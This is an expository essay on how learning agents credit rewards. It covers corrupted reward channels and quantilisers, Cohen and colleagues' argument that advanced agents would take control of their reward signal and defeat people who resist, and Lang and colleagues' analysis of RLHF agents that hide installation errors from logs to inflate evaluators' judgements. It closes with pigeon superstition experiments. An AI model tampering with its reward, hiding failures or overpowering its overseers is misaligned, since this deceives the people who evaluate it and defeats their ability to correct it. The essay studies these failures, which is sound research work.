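| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Left door, reward 0 |

Now suppose someone studies the episodes and estimates the rule's share as X. The episodes are the same in every world, so X is the same too. It is wrong by |X| if λ is 0 and by |X − 1| if λ is 1. These two errors add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. An estimate of 0.3, for example, is off by 0.3 in one world and 0.7 in the other. The same steps with a total loss of c give

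worst-case error ≥ ½ (|X| + |X − c|) ≥ c/2

A randomized estimator does no better, because its answers have the same distribution in every world. Always answering c/2 achieves the bound exactly, so using the data cannot reduce the worst-case error any further.

The proof holds even if the observer knows the decision rule and everything in the world model. Zhu, Chen and colleagues extend it to planners that estimate each action's value from a fixed number of simulated tries, even if the observer can also read the log of every simulation. Checking the model against experience doesn't help either, because the agent only ever opens the left door and the model is right about that door.

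A model that is almost perfect for every action can still be responsible for the whole loss. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 0 and 1, and the model's only mistake is to value the first at 0.001. The decision rule picks the second action if the model values the first above 0, and the third otherwise. The agent earns 0, but would have earned 1 with a perfect model. Under the definition, an error of 0.001 caused the whole loss, although the rule is plainly a bad one.

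### Why trying the other door works

Opening the middle door provides the information missing from the record, because it succeeds at a rate of 1 − λ, which is also the model's share of the loss. After 100 tries, the standard error of the estimated rate is at most 0.05. A single try may provide little information, since finding the reward once rules out only λ = 1.

This intervention changes which door the agent opens and leaves the rooms, the rewards and the odds alone, so any difference in reward must come from the door. More episodes of the agent's usual behaviour would not include that change. Zhu, Chen and colleagues compared observation with intervention in 400 pairs of simulated worlds. The two worlds in each pair shared a learned model and a record of past behaviour, but differed in the effect of one action that the record did not contain. The method attributed failures correctly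 50.25% of the time from the record, which is about chance, and 100% of the time after targeted trials.

Intervening is usually harder than the door example suggests. The experimenter generally has to run the policy that the rule would have produced with a perfect world model, and someone who had a perfect model would hardly need the learned one. Zhu, Chen and colleagues therefore suggest asking whether to trust the model on a particular decision, instead of trying to assign blame. Their method follows the model's recommendation only if the predicted gain exceeds the model's largest plausible error. Over 11,520 simulated requests, this reduced harmful uses of the model from 5.10% to 0.30%.

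### A reward that may be wrong

The reward behind each door was always correct. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, drop that assumption. Their model adds one element to the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem. Every state s has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C turns it into the reward that the agent sees:

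observed reward in s = Cₛ(true reward in s)

C changes nothing where the sensor works. In one example, the reward sensor of a household robot shorts out whenever the robot stands under the shower, so C turns every true reward there into 1. The agent always knows which state it is in but never sees the true reward. Returning to the shower doesn't help, because the fault gives the same reading every time, whereas ordinary noise would average out.

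Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with an agent that knows which world it is in. They prove a no-free-lunch theorem that if any true rewards and any corruption are possible, every policy has at least half the worst-case regret of the worst policy.

Observation alone cannot identify the cause of a reward. For example, a robot can spend its time in the shower or in the kitchen, where it could bake cakes. Its sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen.

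| Place | Reading | True reward if the sensor works | True reward if the sensor inverts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the robot spends 70 of its 100 steps in the shower. It earns 70 if the sensor works and 30 if the sensor inverts everything. Whatever it does, the two totals add up to 100. A robot that knew which world it was in would earn 100 in either, so one that doesn't know must fall short by at least 50 in one of them, and the worst policy falls short by all 100. The general proof pairs every possible world with one in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption is changed so that the readings stay the same.

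As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, this is not surprising. If every form of corruption is possible, the readings carry no information about true reward. Their next result is more troubling because it holds even when only a few states are corrupt, the agent can reach every state and remain there, and good states are plentiful. They compare an agent that maximises the observed reward with one that treats the reading only as evidence and maximises the true reward it expects. In the worst case, both do almost as badly as possible. With ten states at risk of corruption, each can indefinitely lose 0.9 out of a possible 1 at every step.

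This is because both agents, once they have explored everything, settle in whichever state looks best to them. The same readings could come from a world where that state is worth the least and the state with the lowest reading is worth the most. Two faulty sensors are enough to produce such a world. Both agents have visited every state by then, so the kind of exploration that solved the problem of the doors has already failed to help. When the robot moves from the shower to the kitchen, the place it is judging and the condition of its sensor both change, and it cannot separate the two effects using the readings.

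### Judging one state from another

Everitt and colleagues' first remedy is to let the agent learn about one state while it is in another. The robot could go to the kitchen and ask someone there whether standing in the shower is any use. The sensor's condition then stays fixed while the state being judged changes.

They illustrate this with two states and rewards of 0 or 1, where the sensor is faulty in at most one state. An ordinary agent reads 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1), and the agent can rule out only (1, 0), because that would take two faults. Suppose instead that each state also provides a report on the other's reward, and that the reports from both states are (0, 1). If the true rewards were anything else, both states would be faulty, so the true rewards must be (0, 1).

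Two reports are enough here because they agree. If they disagreed, the agent would not know which to believe, so the general theorem has stronger conditions. If at most q places are faulty, the agent must be able to learn about each state either from a place it knows to be safe or from more than 2q places, so that most of the reports are always right. There must be finitely many places, and the agent must be able to reach all of them. Under these conditions, the agent learns every true reward in finite expected time.

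A careful human assessment in the laboratory could serve as the safe place, and stories that describe many situations could supply the majority. Watching a person act protects less well, because a person's actions in one room mostly reveal the value of places within easy reach.

The theorem is best suited to faults that depend on where the agent is. An evaluator who overrates showers would give the same wrong answer in every room, so a majority vote would select that answer. Everitt and colleagues accept that biased or irrational evaluators probably need different assumptions. Asking more human raters doesn't fix the error either if they all like the same irrelevant feature of an answer.

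### Choosing at random among good options

Their other remedy needs no extra data. It uses a quantiliser, an agent that visits every state, lists those whose observed reward is above some threshold, picks one at random and stays there. Suppose there are 1,000 states and one is corrupt. The theorem sets the threshold at about 0.968 and assumes that high rewards are common enough for about 32 states to reach it. The quantiliser then has roughly a one in 32 chance of picking the corrupt state. Otherwise it earns at least 0.968, so its average true reward is at least

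0.968 × (1 − 1/32) ≈ 0.94

The guarantee depends on good states greatly outnumbering corrupt ones. Its simple form also requires that the agent can stay in any state it chooses. Everitt and colleagues ran simulations on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, a few goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had a true reward of 0.1. The table gives the average true reward per step over 100 runs. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates how much reward each action leads to and usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

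| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantiliser, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.765 |

Q-learning found the corrupt tile and stayed there, with an observed reward of about 0.92 throughout. The quantiliser did well with several goal tiles and poorly with only one, although lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised its average with one goal tile to 0.378. Its results also varied widely between runs, as expected of an agent that makes one random choice and sticks to it.

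A quantiliser does not identify which state is corrupt. It gives up some observed reward to make a bad mistake less likely, and how much it gives up depends on the task. Everitt and colleagues cite a boat-racing game in which an agent trained by Dario Amodei and Jack Clark learned to circle a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets and losing every race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so a quantiliser could have chosen among many winning strategies while giving up little observed reward. An agent that seized control of its own reward signal might observe far more reward than it could get by doing the task as intended, so a quantiliser would have to give up much more to avoid doing the same.

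### The world or the signal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that if a sufficiently capable agent investigated where its reward comes from, the result would be bad for the people who built it.

Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a magic box in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for The Conversation. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. A camera films the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera sees, and both explanations fit every past reward equally well. The agent can test these explanations by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the paper, which refutes the box explanation, and from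 then on the agent tries to control what the camera sees.

All reward reaches the agent through the camera, so the test can only support the camera explanation. The test identifies a cause, as opening the middle door did, but that cause is the physical source of the reward, and the builders wanted the agent to learn what the reward stood for.

That past rewards fit both explanations is simply a fact about the set-up. Cohen and colleagues need assumptions to predict what the agent will do about it:

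1. It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of testing them.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the camera explanation.
4. It can run the test cheaply.

They also assume that a sufficiently wide range of actions probably includes some way to take control of the reward signal, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would defeat people who tried to stop it. From all six assumptions, they conclude that such an agent would be catastrophic.

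Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that an agent shaped by reward need not care about reward or wonder where it comes from, which bears on the first assumption. Cohen replies in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* that some tasks require an agent to work out where reward comes from. An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each, has to learn what earns reward in each game before it can do well. Cohen expects an agent that has learned this strategy to try it elsewhere and find that it works there too. The video game example is persuasive, but the extension to other tasks is less so, because an agent can understand how a reward arises without wanting it. Cohen's argument is clearest for agents that plan with a learned model, and Turner's essay does not cover such agents.

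Cohen concedes that the third assumption can fail. For a program that has only seen chessboards, "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler theory than one that includes the Earth, a computer and a memory cell that records the result. Agents that work in the real world have to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the theory about the signal adds little complexity for them. Cohen allows a 25% chance that the assumption fails for at least 35% of very advanced agents, and describes the essay's estimates as deliberately optimistic.

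In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview for the podcast Hear This Idea, a presenter suggests teaching the agent the difference by holding up the paper during training and marking those rewards as false. Cohen answers that the new data would fit just as well with a slightly longer theory, in which the reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button that marks it as false. Repeating the process might eventually make the theory about the signal so complicated that the agent would dismiss it, and Cohen would like someone to find out whether that works.

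Developers can also design agents that violate the assumptions. Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent that judges each plan by the worst result that any plausible model predicts, so it tends to avoid unfamiliar experiments. An agent that maximises only its next few rewards has little reason to sacrifice any of them for tests. Like the quantiliser, these agents avoid the danger without finding out what produced the reward.

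### Worst cases and typical ones

A worst-case bound guarantees that any given method fails in some possible world, but it doesn't specify how common such worlds are. If every value of λ is equally likely, answering one half in the three-door problem is off by a quarter on average, which is half the worst-case error. A robot that relies on its sensor and stays in the shower loses all 100 points in the inverted world, but if only one world in a hundred is inverted, it loses one point on average. Estimates like these require knowing how often models and sensors fail, which can't be learned from the episodes themselves.

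The three-door result also depends on an agent that never opens the middle door. Policies trained by policy gradients choose actions partly at random, so they will eventually try any action that keeps some probability. An action with a probability of one in a thousand comes up about once every thousand attempts, and running that many attempts is practical in a simulated game. An answer that a language model gives once in a billion attempts will probably never appear in training.

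Even a rare fault can determine the outcome, because an agent that maximises reward doesn't choose states at random. Suppose one state in a thousand has a faulty sensor that reads 1, while the sensors in all the other states read less. An inspector who checks a state at random will find the fault one time in a thousand, but an agent that looks for the highest reading will end up there every time. In Everitt and colleagues' examples, including the boat race, the corrupt states were exactly the ones the agent preferred.

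## When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

A reward can be wrong because a sensor is faulty or because a conscientious evaluator did not see everything. Someone who judges an AI agent's work often sees only a log, a summary or a final answer and has to guess the rest, so the judgement depends partly on the guess. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out which policies RLHF produces in this situation and whether knowing how the evaluator guesses would help.

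### What comparisons reveal when nothing is hidden

The standard model of raters' choices in RLHF, called Boltzmann rationality, assumes that a rater who compares two episodes usually picks the one with the higher return but sometimes makes a mistake, most often when the returns are close:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(β(G(A) − G(B))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

G(A) is the return of episode A, and β measures how reliable the rater is. When β is 1, the rater picks the better episode 73% of the time if the returns differ by 1, and 88% of the time if they differ by 2.

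Each percentage corresponds to exactly one difference, so the calculation also works in reverse. If a rater prefers A to B 73% of the time, A's return must be higher by 1. Enough of these comparisons determine the difference in return between any two episodes. Only a constant added to every return remains unknown, and it doesn't matter for training. Adding 10 to every episode's return raises every policy's average by 10, so the best policy stays the same.

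In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved exactly what comparisons of whole episodes leave undetermined about the reward for each step. Someone can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function that has the same value in every starting state. Over a whole episode these additions cancel, apart from a constant, so the comparisons can't settle which step deserved the credit. The additions don't change the best policy, because it depends only on the returns. The comparisons also leave open the rewards for anything that can't happen in the training environment, which becomes a problem if the policy later runs somewhere else.

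The result depends on the rater's mistakes. Suppose a safe action always returns 1, and a gamble returns 0 or X with equal odds. The gamble is the better choice only if X is more than 2, but a rater who never errs ranks X above 1 and 1 above 0 whether X is 1.5 or 10. If the rater errs in the way the model assumes, we can also infer how large X is from how often they err. As Skalse and colleagues point out, many other kinds of error would not allow this, and even with Boltzmann errors we would need unlimited data to infer X exactly.

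### Returns as they look to the evaluator

Lang and colleagues keep the Boltzmann model but let the evaluator compare what the episodes *appear* to be worth. After seeing observations o, the evaluator has a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each episode s that might have taken place. The apparent return of an episode is the average return under that belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) G(s′), summed over all episodes s′, where o is what the evaluator sees of s

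Standard RLHF treats each judgement as if the evaluator had seen the whole episode. If a given episode always looks the same to the evaluator, then with unlimited data the reward model learns the apparent return G_obs instead of the actual return G, and training favours the policy with the highest average G_obs. Direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

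An evaluator can be wrong about an episode in either direction:

overestimation error = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation error = max(0, G − G_obs)

Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two kinds of bad behaviour. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and average apparent return are both higher than those of a reference policy. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and average true return are both lower than the reference policy's.

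A policy is "deceptive" here if it systematically causes false beliefs that raise its score, whether or not it intends to deceive. Overjustification is less familiar, because it leaves the evaluator better informed. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who has an hour a week with an adviser. The student could summarise last week's work in 15 minutes but spends the whole hour on it, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

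Their main theorem applies to any policy that has the highest apparent return but not the highest true return. If a given episode always looks the same to the evaluator, such a policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that has the highest true return but not the highest apparent return.

The proof is short. For any episode, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals the apparent return minus the true return, since at most one of the errors is above zero. The same therefore holds for a policy's averages:

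average overestimation − average underestimation = average apparent return − average true return

Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises the apparent return and lowers the true return, so the right-hand side goes up. The left-hand side must go up too, so overestimation has risen or underestimation has fallen. If overestimation has risen, the policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because its apparent return is also higher. If underestimation has fallen, it meets the definition of overjustification, because its true return is lower.

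The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, and it doesn't predict how large the loss will be or how often it will occur. A mistaken evaluator doesn't always lead to a bad policy. In one example from Lang and colleagues, the learned policy is the best available, although the evaluator overrates it. In another, the evaluator underrates the learned policy, which is still a poor choice.

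### An error missing from the log

In the main example, an agent installs software on a user's computer and the evaluator sees only the log. The agent first installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1. It can then stop or try to install another package, CUDA, which adds 10 if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can run the CUDA installation so that any error appears in the log, or so that the log omits it. The user dislikes a hidden failure more, by an extra penalty k.

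If the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, either the agent stopped or the installation failed and the error is missing. The evaluator gives the second explanation a probability h. The true returns are 1 for stopping and 1 − 5 − k = −4 − k for the missing error, so this log looks worth

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − k) = 1 − h(5 + k)

A failure that does appear in the log looks worth exactly what it is worth, −4. The two ways of installing CUDA differ only when the installation fails, so training favours the missing error if

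1 − h(5 + k) > −4, or h < 5 / (5 + k)

With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 5/6, so an evaluator who sees nothing about CUDA in the log must be more than 83% sure that an error is missing from it before training favours the ordinary installation. With a penalty of 5, the threshold falls to 50%. A harsher penalty helps only because the evaluator applies it, in proportion to h, to every log that might omit a failure.

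Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, the penalty is 1 and h is 0.5.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True average return | Apparent average return | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Installs CUDA, with errors in the log | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Installs CUDA, with errors missing | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The last policy looks best to the evaluator, although the second is better. This is deceptive inflation, because both the overestimation and the apparent return have increased. Lang and colleagues tested the formula by training reward models on the choices of a simulated evaluator, across many combinations of belief and penalty. The learned behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts, which confirms the algebra but is not evidence about how real evaluators read logs.

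### Why the right amount of suspicion may not exist

Making the evaluator more suspicious works in the example above, but it fails when the installation is unlikely to succeed. If the chance of success is below one in three, the agent should install the drivers and stop. Suppose the chance is one in ten, the penalty is still 1, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a log without CUDA hides a failure. Stopping is worth 1, but the evaluator values it at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with errors in the log is worth −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly, so training favours an installation that fails nine times out of ten. The agent loses 3.5 on average to show that it isn't hiding a failure, which is called overjustification.

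With a more trusting evaluator, the errors would go missing again. No value of h leads to the right policy here, because installing with errors missing always looks better than stopping. Stopping always produces the doubtful log, while installing this way produces it only after a failure and otherwise produces a visible success.

The problem arises because the evaluator interprets every log with the same belief, whichever policy produced it. Lang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator knew exactly which policy was running and reasoned perfectly, the average apparent return would equal the average true return. Such an evaluator would know that a log without CUDA is harmless if the agent always stops after installing the drivers, but means the installation failed if the agent always tries to install CUDA with error messages hidden. Lang and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, and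 an evaluator who knew the policy that well could work out its average return without seeing any logs.

A second example reverses the problem, because here the log can omit a success. After installing Python, the agent can stop or install the NumPy package. A quiet installation leaves nothing in the log if it succeeds and an error if it fails. A verbose one also records success, but in a long log that the user would rather not read. Relative to stopping, a quiet success is worth 5, a verbose success 4, and a failure −1. The chance of success is again one half. The table shows how each choice looks to two evaluators. When the log doesn't mention NumPy, one thinks a quiet success is 90% likely and the other thinks it is 10% likely.

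| After installing Python, the agent | True average | Apparent average, 90% belief | Apparent average, 10% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs NumPy quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Installs NumPy verbosely | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A trusting evaluator trains an agent that does nothing and is still rewarded, while a sceptical one trains an agent that fills the log. The behaviour switches at a belief of 30%, where stopping looks worth 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. The quiet installation is the best choice, but it never looks best to the evaluator, because stopping produces the same log as a quiet success without the risk of a visible failure.

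Evaluators cannot always compensate for their partial view by answering strategically, as Lang and colleagues show with another small example. Two outcomes look identical to the evaluator, and the action that leads to the better one occasionally goes visibly wrong. Standard RLHF never favours that action, however the evaluator answers.

### Hiding bad luck

So far the agent's own choices have produced the doubtful logs. Lang and colleagues also describe a policy that hides a bad event the agent did not cause. Each episode starts in a bad, good or neutral state, with illustrative values of −10, 1 and 0, and the agent has no influence over which. Every episode ends in the neutral state. From the good state the agent always goes there directly. From the bad state it can either go there directly or pass through the good state first, which is obviously better because it earns an extra 1.

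The evaluator can't tell the bad state from the good one, so a step in either is doubtful. If it sees one doubtful step followed by the neutral state, the starting state could have been good or bad. Suppose it gives the two equal odds. Two doubtful steps are only possible if the starting state was bad.

| From the bad start, the agent goes | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the neutral state | −10 | −4.5 |
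| Through the good state | −9 | −9 |

Training favours the direct route, which gives up 1 to keep the evaluator unsure about the start. With the signs reversed, so that the doubtful start is very good and the detour loses something, training favours the detour because it reveals the good start. In both cases, an evaluator who can't separate the agent's decisions from its circumstances rewards the agent for how those circumstances look.

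### What stays unknown even with a correct model of the evaluator

These failures arise partly because standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything. If developers instead knew what the evaluator saw and exactly what the evaluator believed, they could look for rewards that explain the judgements given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that this can recover every return up to a constant in some cases but not in others.

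The theorem uses two linear maps. Γ turns rewards for individual states into returns for whole episodes, by adding them up with any discount. B turns the returns of episodes into apparent returns, by averaging them under the evaluator's beliefs. A return function fits the feedback if and only if it equals the true one plus a constant plus some element of

ker B ∩ im Γ

The image of Γ, im Γ, contains every set of returns that can come from rewards on states. The kernel of B, ker B, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero whatever the evaluator sees. The ambiguity consists of the changes that belong to both. If the only such change is zero, the feedback identifies the returns.

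In the NumPy example the ambiguity vanishes. The evaluator can't tell a quiet success from stopping after Python, but every other episode is clear, and the learner can work out the missing values from them:

1. Stopping at the very start and failing at the very start are both clear, and comparing them shows that a failure costs 1.
2. Installing Python and then failing is clear too. Adding back the 1 gives the return for installing Python and stopping, which the evaluator never recognises with certainty.
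3. An evaluator with a 90% belief in quiet success judges the doubtful log to be worth 4.5 more than that. A quiet success must therefore be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5 more than stopping.

The second step assumes that a failure reduces the return by the same amount wherever it happens. This assumption, that returns are sums of rewards on states, supplies the information missing from the log.

No such workaround exists in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the log would have omitted an error, and neither kind of success produces any other log. The feedback therefore determines only the average reward of the two kinds, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each is. If the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, the true reward of 10 for each fits the judgements perfectly, but so do rewards of 110 for success when the log would omit errors and −90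 for ordinary success. An agent trained on the second pair of rewards would leave errors out of the log, even though the developers had modelled the evaluator correctly.

Small details of an environment can determine whether rewards can be identified. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, two states look identical to the evaluator, but one tends to last longer before the evaluator next sees something clear. That difference in delay is enough to identify their rewards.

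Even a correct model of the evaluator can do harm if ambiguity remains. Suppose options a and b look the same to the evaluator and are each worth 1, while option c looks different and is worth 2. Standard RLHF correctly chooses c, because the evaluator rates both a and b at 1. A learner that knows the evaluator can't tell a from b and considers them equally likely could equally well conclude that a is worth 5 and b is worth −3, since these also average to 1, and it would then choose a.

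Lang and colleagues tried the corrected method on four versions of the installation examples, again with a simulated evaluator and a penalty of 1.

| Task | Chance of success | Evaluator's belief | Standard RLHF | With the evaluator's beliefs modelled | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% that an error is missing | Install, errors missing | Install, errors missing | Install, errors in the log |
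| CUDA | 10% | 90% that an error is missing | Install, errors in the log | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% that it installed quietly | Stop | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% that it installed quietly | Install verbosely | Install quietly | Install quietly |

Standard RLHF was wrong in all four cases, and the corrected method was right in three. Lang and colleagues attribute the CUDA success to luck, because other rewards would have fitted the feedback equally well. All ten training runs gave the same answer, which suggests that something in the training procedure, rather than the feedback, led to the right rewards. The theorem supports only the two NumPy results.

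### Nobody knows what the evaluator believes

The researchers wrote the simulated evaluator's beliefs themselves as a table of numbers, which isn't available for real evaluators. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people's beliefs differ, and that nobody forms a probability for every possible history of a complicated environment. They also consider Boltzmann rationality unrealistic, though they expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad as those in their model.

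Their first reply is a robustness theorem. If the ambiguity vanishes and the assumed beliefs are wrong by a sufficiently small amount ρ, the error in the inferred returns is at most

ρ × (size of the true returns) × (a factor that depends on the beliefs and the environment)

Small mistakes about the evaluator therefore cause only small mistakes about the returns. How small depends on the last factor, which can be very large when the evaluator's judgements barely reflect the quantity the learner needs.

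The NumPy example shows both situations. If the evaluator's belief in quiet success is 90%, the doubtful log looks worth 4.5 more than stopping. Developers who wrongly assume a belief of 80% will infer that quiet success is worth 4.5 / 0.8 ≈ 5.6 instead of 5, and will still train the right policy. If the evaluator's belief is actually 10%, the doubtful log looks worth only 0.5 more than stopping. Developers who assume 20% will infer a value of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, half the correct figure. The quiet installation then seems worth 0.75 on average, less than the 1.5 for the verbose one, so training brings back the cluttered log. Any assumption above 12.5% would have the same effect. When an evaluator almost never suspects the truth, their feedback hardly depends on it, so developers need to know the evaluator's beliefs very precisely.

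Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, try to make the evaluator's beliefs easier to specify. They assume that the evaluator thinks in features, such as whether some code is valid or contains a security hole, rather than assigning probabilities to whole histories. The evaluator's belief about an episode is then a list of numbers for how strongly each feature seems to be present. The judgement is the sum of these numbers, each weighted by how much the evaluator values the feature.

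In one example, a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball, and some evaluators watching on video approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. A learner that accounted for this mistake could attribute the approval to grasping and leave hovering unrewarded.

Their example about code shows what this could achieve. An evaluator scores several pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them. If none of the other pieces has a hole, the scores contain no information about how the evaluator feels about security holes, and a return function that rewards them fits perfectly. If the evaluator notices a hole in an additional piece, the learner can work out the penalty. For example, if valid code scores 4 and this piece, which is valid apart from the hole, scores −6, the learner can conclude that a hole is worth −10. If the learner also knows that the evaluator missed the first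 hole, it can correct that piece's score from 4 to −6.

In general, the ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible episode are a weighted sum of feature lists that the evaluator has believed at some point. Lang and Forré call such a model of the evaluator "complete".

Developers don't know an evaluator's features either, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement further. A substitute model is enough if it *covers* the real one, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of true returns and feedback that the real one allows. If the substitute is also complete, fitting it to the feedback gives the correct returns.

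Lang and Forré suggest building the substitute from a large AI model. The model's internal activity when it processes the whole episode would stand for the true features, and its activity when it processes only what the evaluator saw would stand for the believed ones. This requires human concepts to correspond to simple linear combinations of the model's internal activity, for which interpretability research provides some support. It also requires the model to miss whatever the evaluator misses. When the evaluator lacks information, showing the model the same limited view may be enough. When the evaluator has the information but doesn't understand it, the model would have to imitate the misunderstanding, perhaps after an instruction to think like a typical evaluator. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and leave experiments to later work.

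Meeting one requirement can also make the other harder to meet. A richer set of features is more likely to cover the evaluator's real ones, but Lang and Forré prove that a covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the model it replaces. Outside knowledge can reduce this ambiguity. In one of their examples, a robot hand presses a button on a small grid that the evaluator sees only from below. The feedback is ambiguous if the reward may depend on which way round the scene is, but the ambiguity disappears if the developers assume that it doesn't. This assumption is safe for a button, but for a large AI model with many thousands of internal features, someone would have to find many such assumptions and be right about them.

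Lang and colleagues also mention two approaches that don't depend on modelling beliefs. The evaluator could ask the policy what happened out of view, which requires a way to get accurate answers from it. Developers could also pay for a few judgements from people who see everything and combine them with many cheaper ones. In the CUDA example, evaluators who could see which installation had run would compare the two kinds of success directly, and their choices would determine both rewards.

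## Experiments with animals, human learners and human trainers

Animals and people also have to work out what earned them a reward, and psychologists have spent most of a century studying how they do it. In some of the best-known experiments, food arrived on a schedule regardless of what the animal did.

### Pigeons fed by a clock

B. F. Skinner's *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948) describes eight hungry pigeons that spent a few minutes a day in a cage where a clock presented food every 15 seconds. Six developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly in counting them. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums. None of these habits had been noticeable before the feeding began.

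Skinner explained the birds' habits with a feedback loop. A bird happens to be doing something when food arrives, so it does that more often, which makes it more likely to be doing the same thing when food next arrives. One bird, fed by a timer once a minute, acquired a sideways hop. After Skinner switched off the timer, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before the habit faded, and it began hopping again when the food returned. When Skinner extinguished the hop a second time and restarted the timer, the bird took to walking around the cage instead and never resumed hopping.

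A policy gradient without a baseline can get into the same loop. Suppose a policy hops or walks with equal probability, every action earns a reward of 1, one parameter sets the odds, and the step size is 1. If the policy hops three times in a row, the probability of hopping rises from 50% to 62%, then 71%, then 76%. The average update is zero, since walking would have gained just as much if it had come first, but whichever behaviour is chosen more often early on becomes more likely. With a baseline of 1, the expected reward, every update is zero and the odds stay equal.

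Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, doubted that accidental reward had created the pigeons' habits. They fed four pigeons regardless of what the birds did, either every 12 seconds or at varying intervals that averaged about 8 seconds, while an observer recorded each bird's behaviour from moment to moment. The behaviour fell into two classes. The first, which included turning and wing-flapping, occurred soon after a feeding, when no more food was due, so food rarely followed it directly. The second began later and continued until the food came. In all four birds, this second class eventually became pecking at the wall that held the feeder.

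Accidental reward does not easily explain how pecking took over. In the early sessions three of the four birds mostly kept their heads in the feeder opening, so this behaviour coincided with food most often. Skinner's loop should have strengthened it, but it dropped out abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird did not peck at all in its first seven sessions, then pecked at nearly full strength from the eighth.

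Staddon and Simmelhag propose instead that pigeons naturally peck at food, and that behaviour linked to food comes to occur whenever food is due, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated before they were fed. They cite a 1969 experiment in which pigeons kept pecking a lit key even though each peck turned off the light and cancelled the food. They admit that this explanation can't be complete, because another experimenter had got pigeons to peck a key when the reward was a reduction in electric shock, and it isn't clear why shock would make a pigeon peck.

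Timberlake and Lucas (1985) tested whether accidental reward could at least maintain an existing habit. Eldridge, Pear and colleagues (1988) report that Timberlake and Lucas trained pigeons to turn or peck for food, then delivered food every 15 seconds regardless of what the birds did. Pecking declined rapidly. This result counts against Skinner, but it also fits poorly with Staddon and Simmelhag's finding that pigeons went on pecking for at least 45 sessions under a similar schedule.

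Skinner stood by his observation. In an extract in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection*, he says he is "quite sure of my original observation" after repeating it many times, often in front of a lecture audience. *Superstitious behavior in humans and nonhumans* (Ono, 1990) also questions whether the later studies replicated the original, because they concentrated on how the birds behaved once their habits had settled. Both accounts could be right about different stages. Accidental reward may start many short-lived habits, and the pigeon's existing tendencies may then determine which one lasts.

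A language model also has strong tendencies before its first reward, which come from pretraining on text. Its behaviour after reinforcement learning is therefore not a reliable record of what the rewards favoured. Similarly, in Staddon and Simmelhag's experiment, pigeons that had to peck a key to get food behaved much the same between feedings as pigeons that got food whatever they did. Someone who watched only the birds would have struggled to tell which ones had to peck.

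### Crediting the right choice

Unearned rewards can mislead people too. In *Superstitious Behavior in Humans*, Ono (1987) gave 20 undergraduates points on a counter at fixed or varying intervals of 30 or 60 seconds, whatever they did, and some developed their own superstitious habits. But people and other primates are usually good at identifying which choice produced a reward, and experiments on monkeys suggest that this ability is separate from the basic ability to learn from reward.

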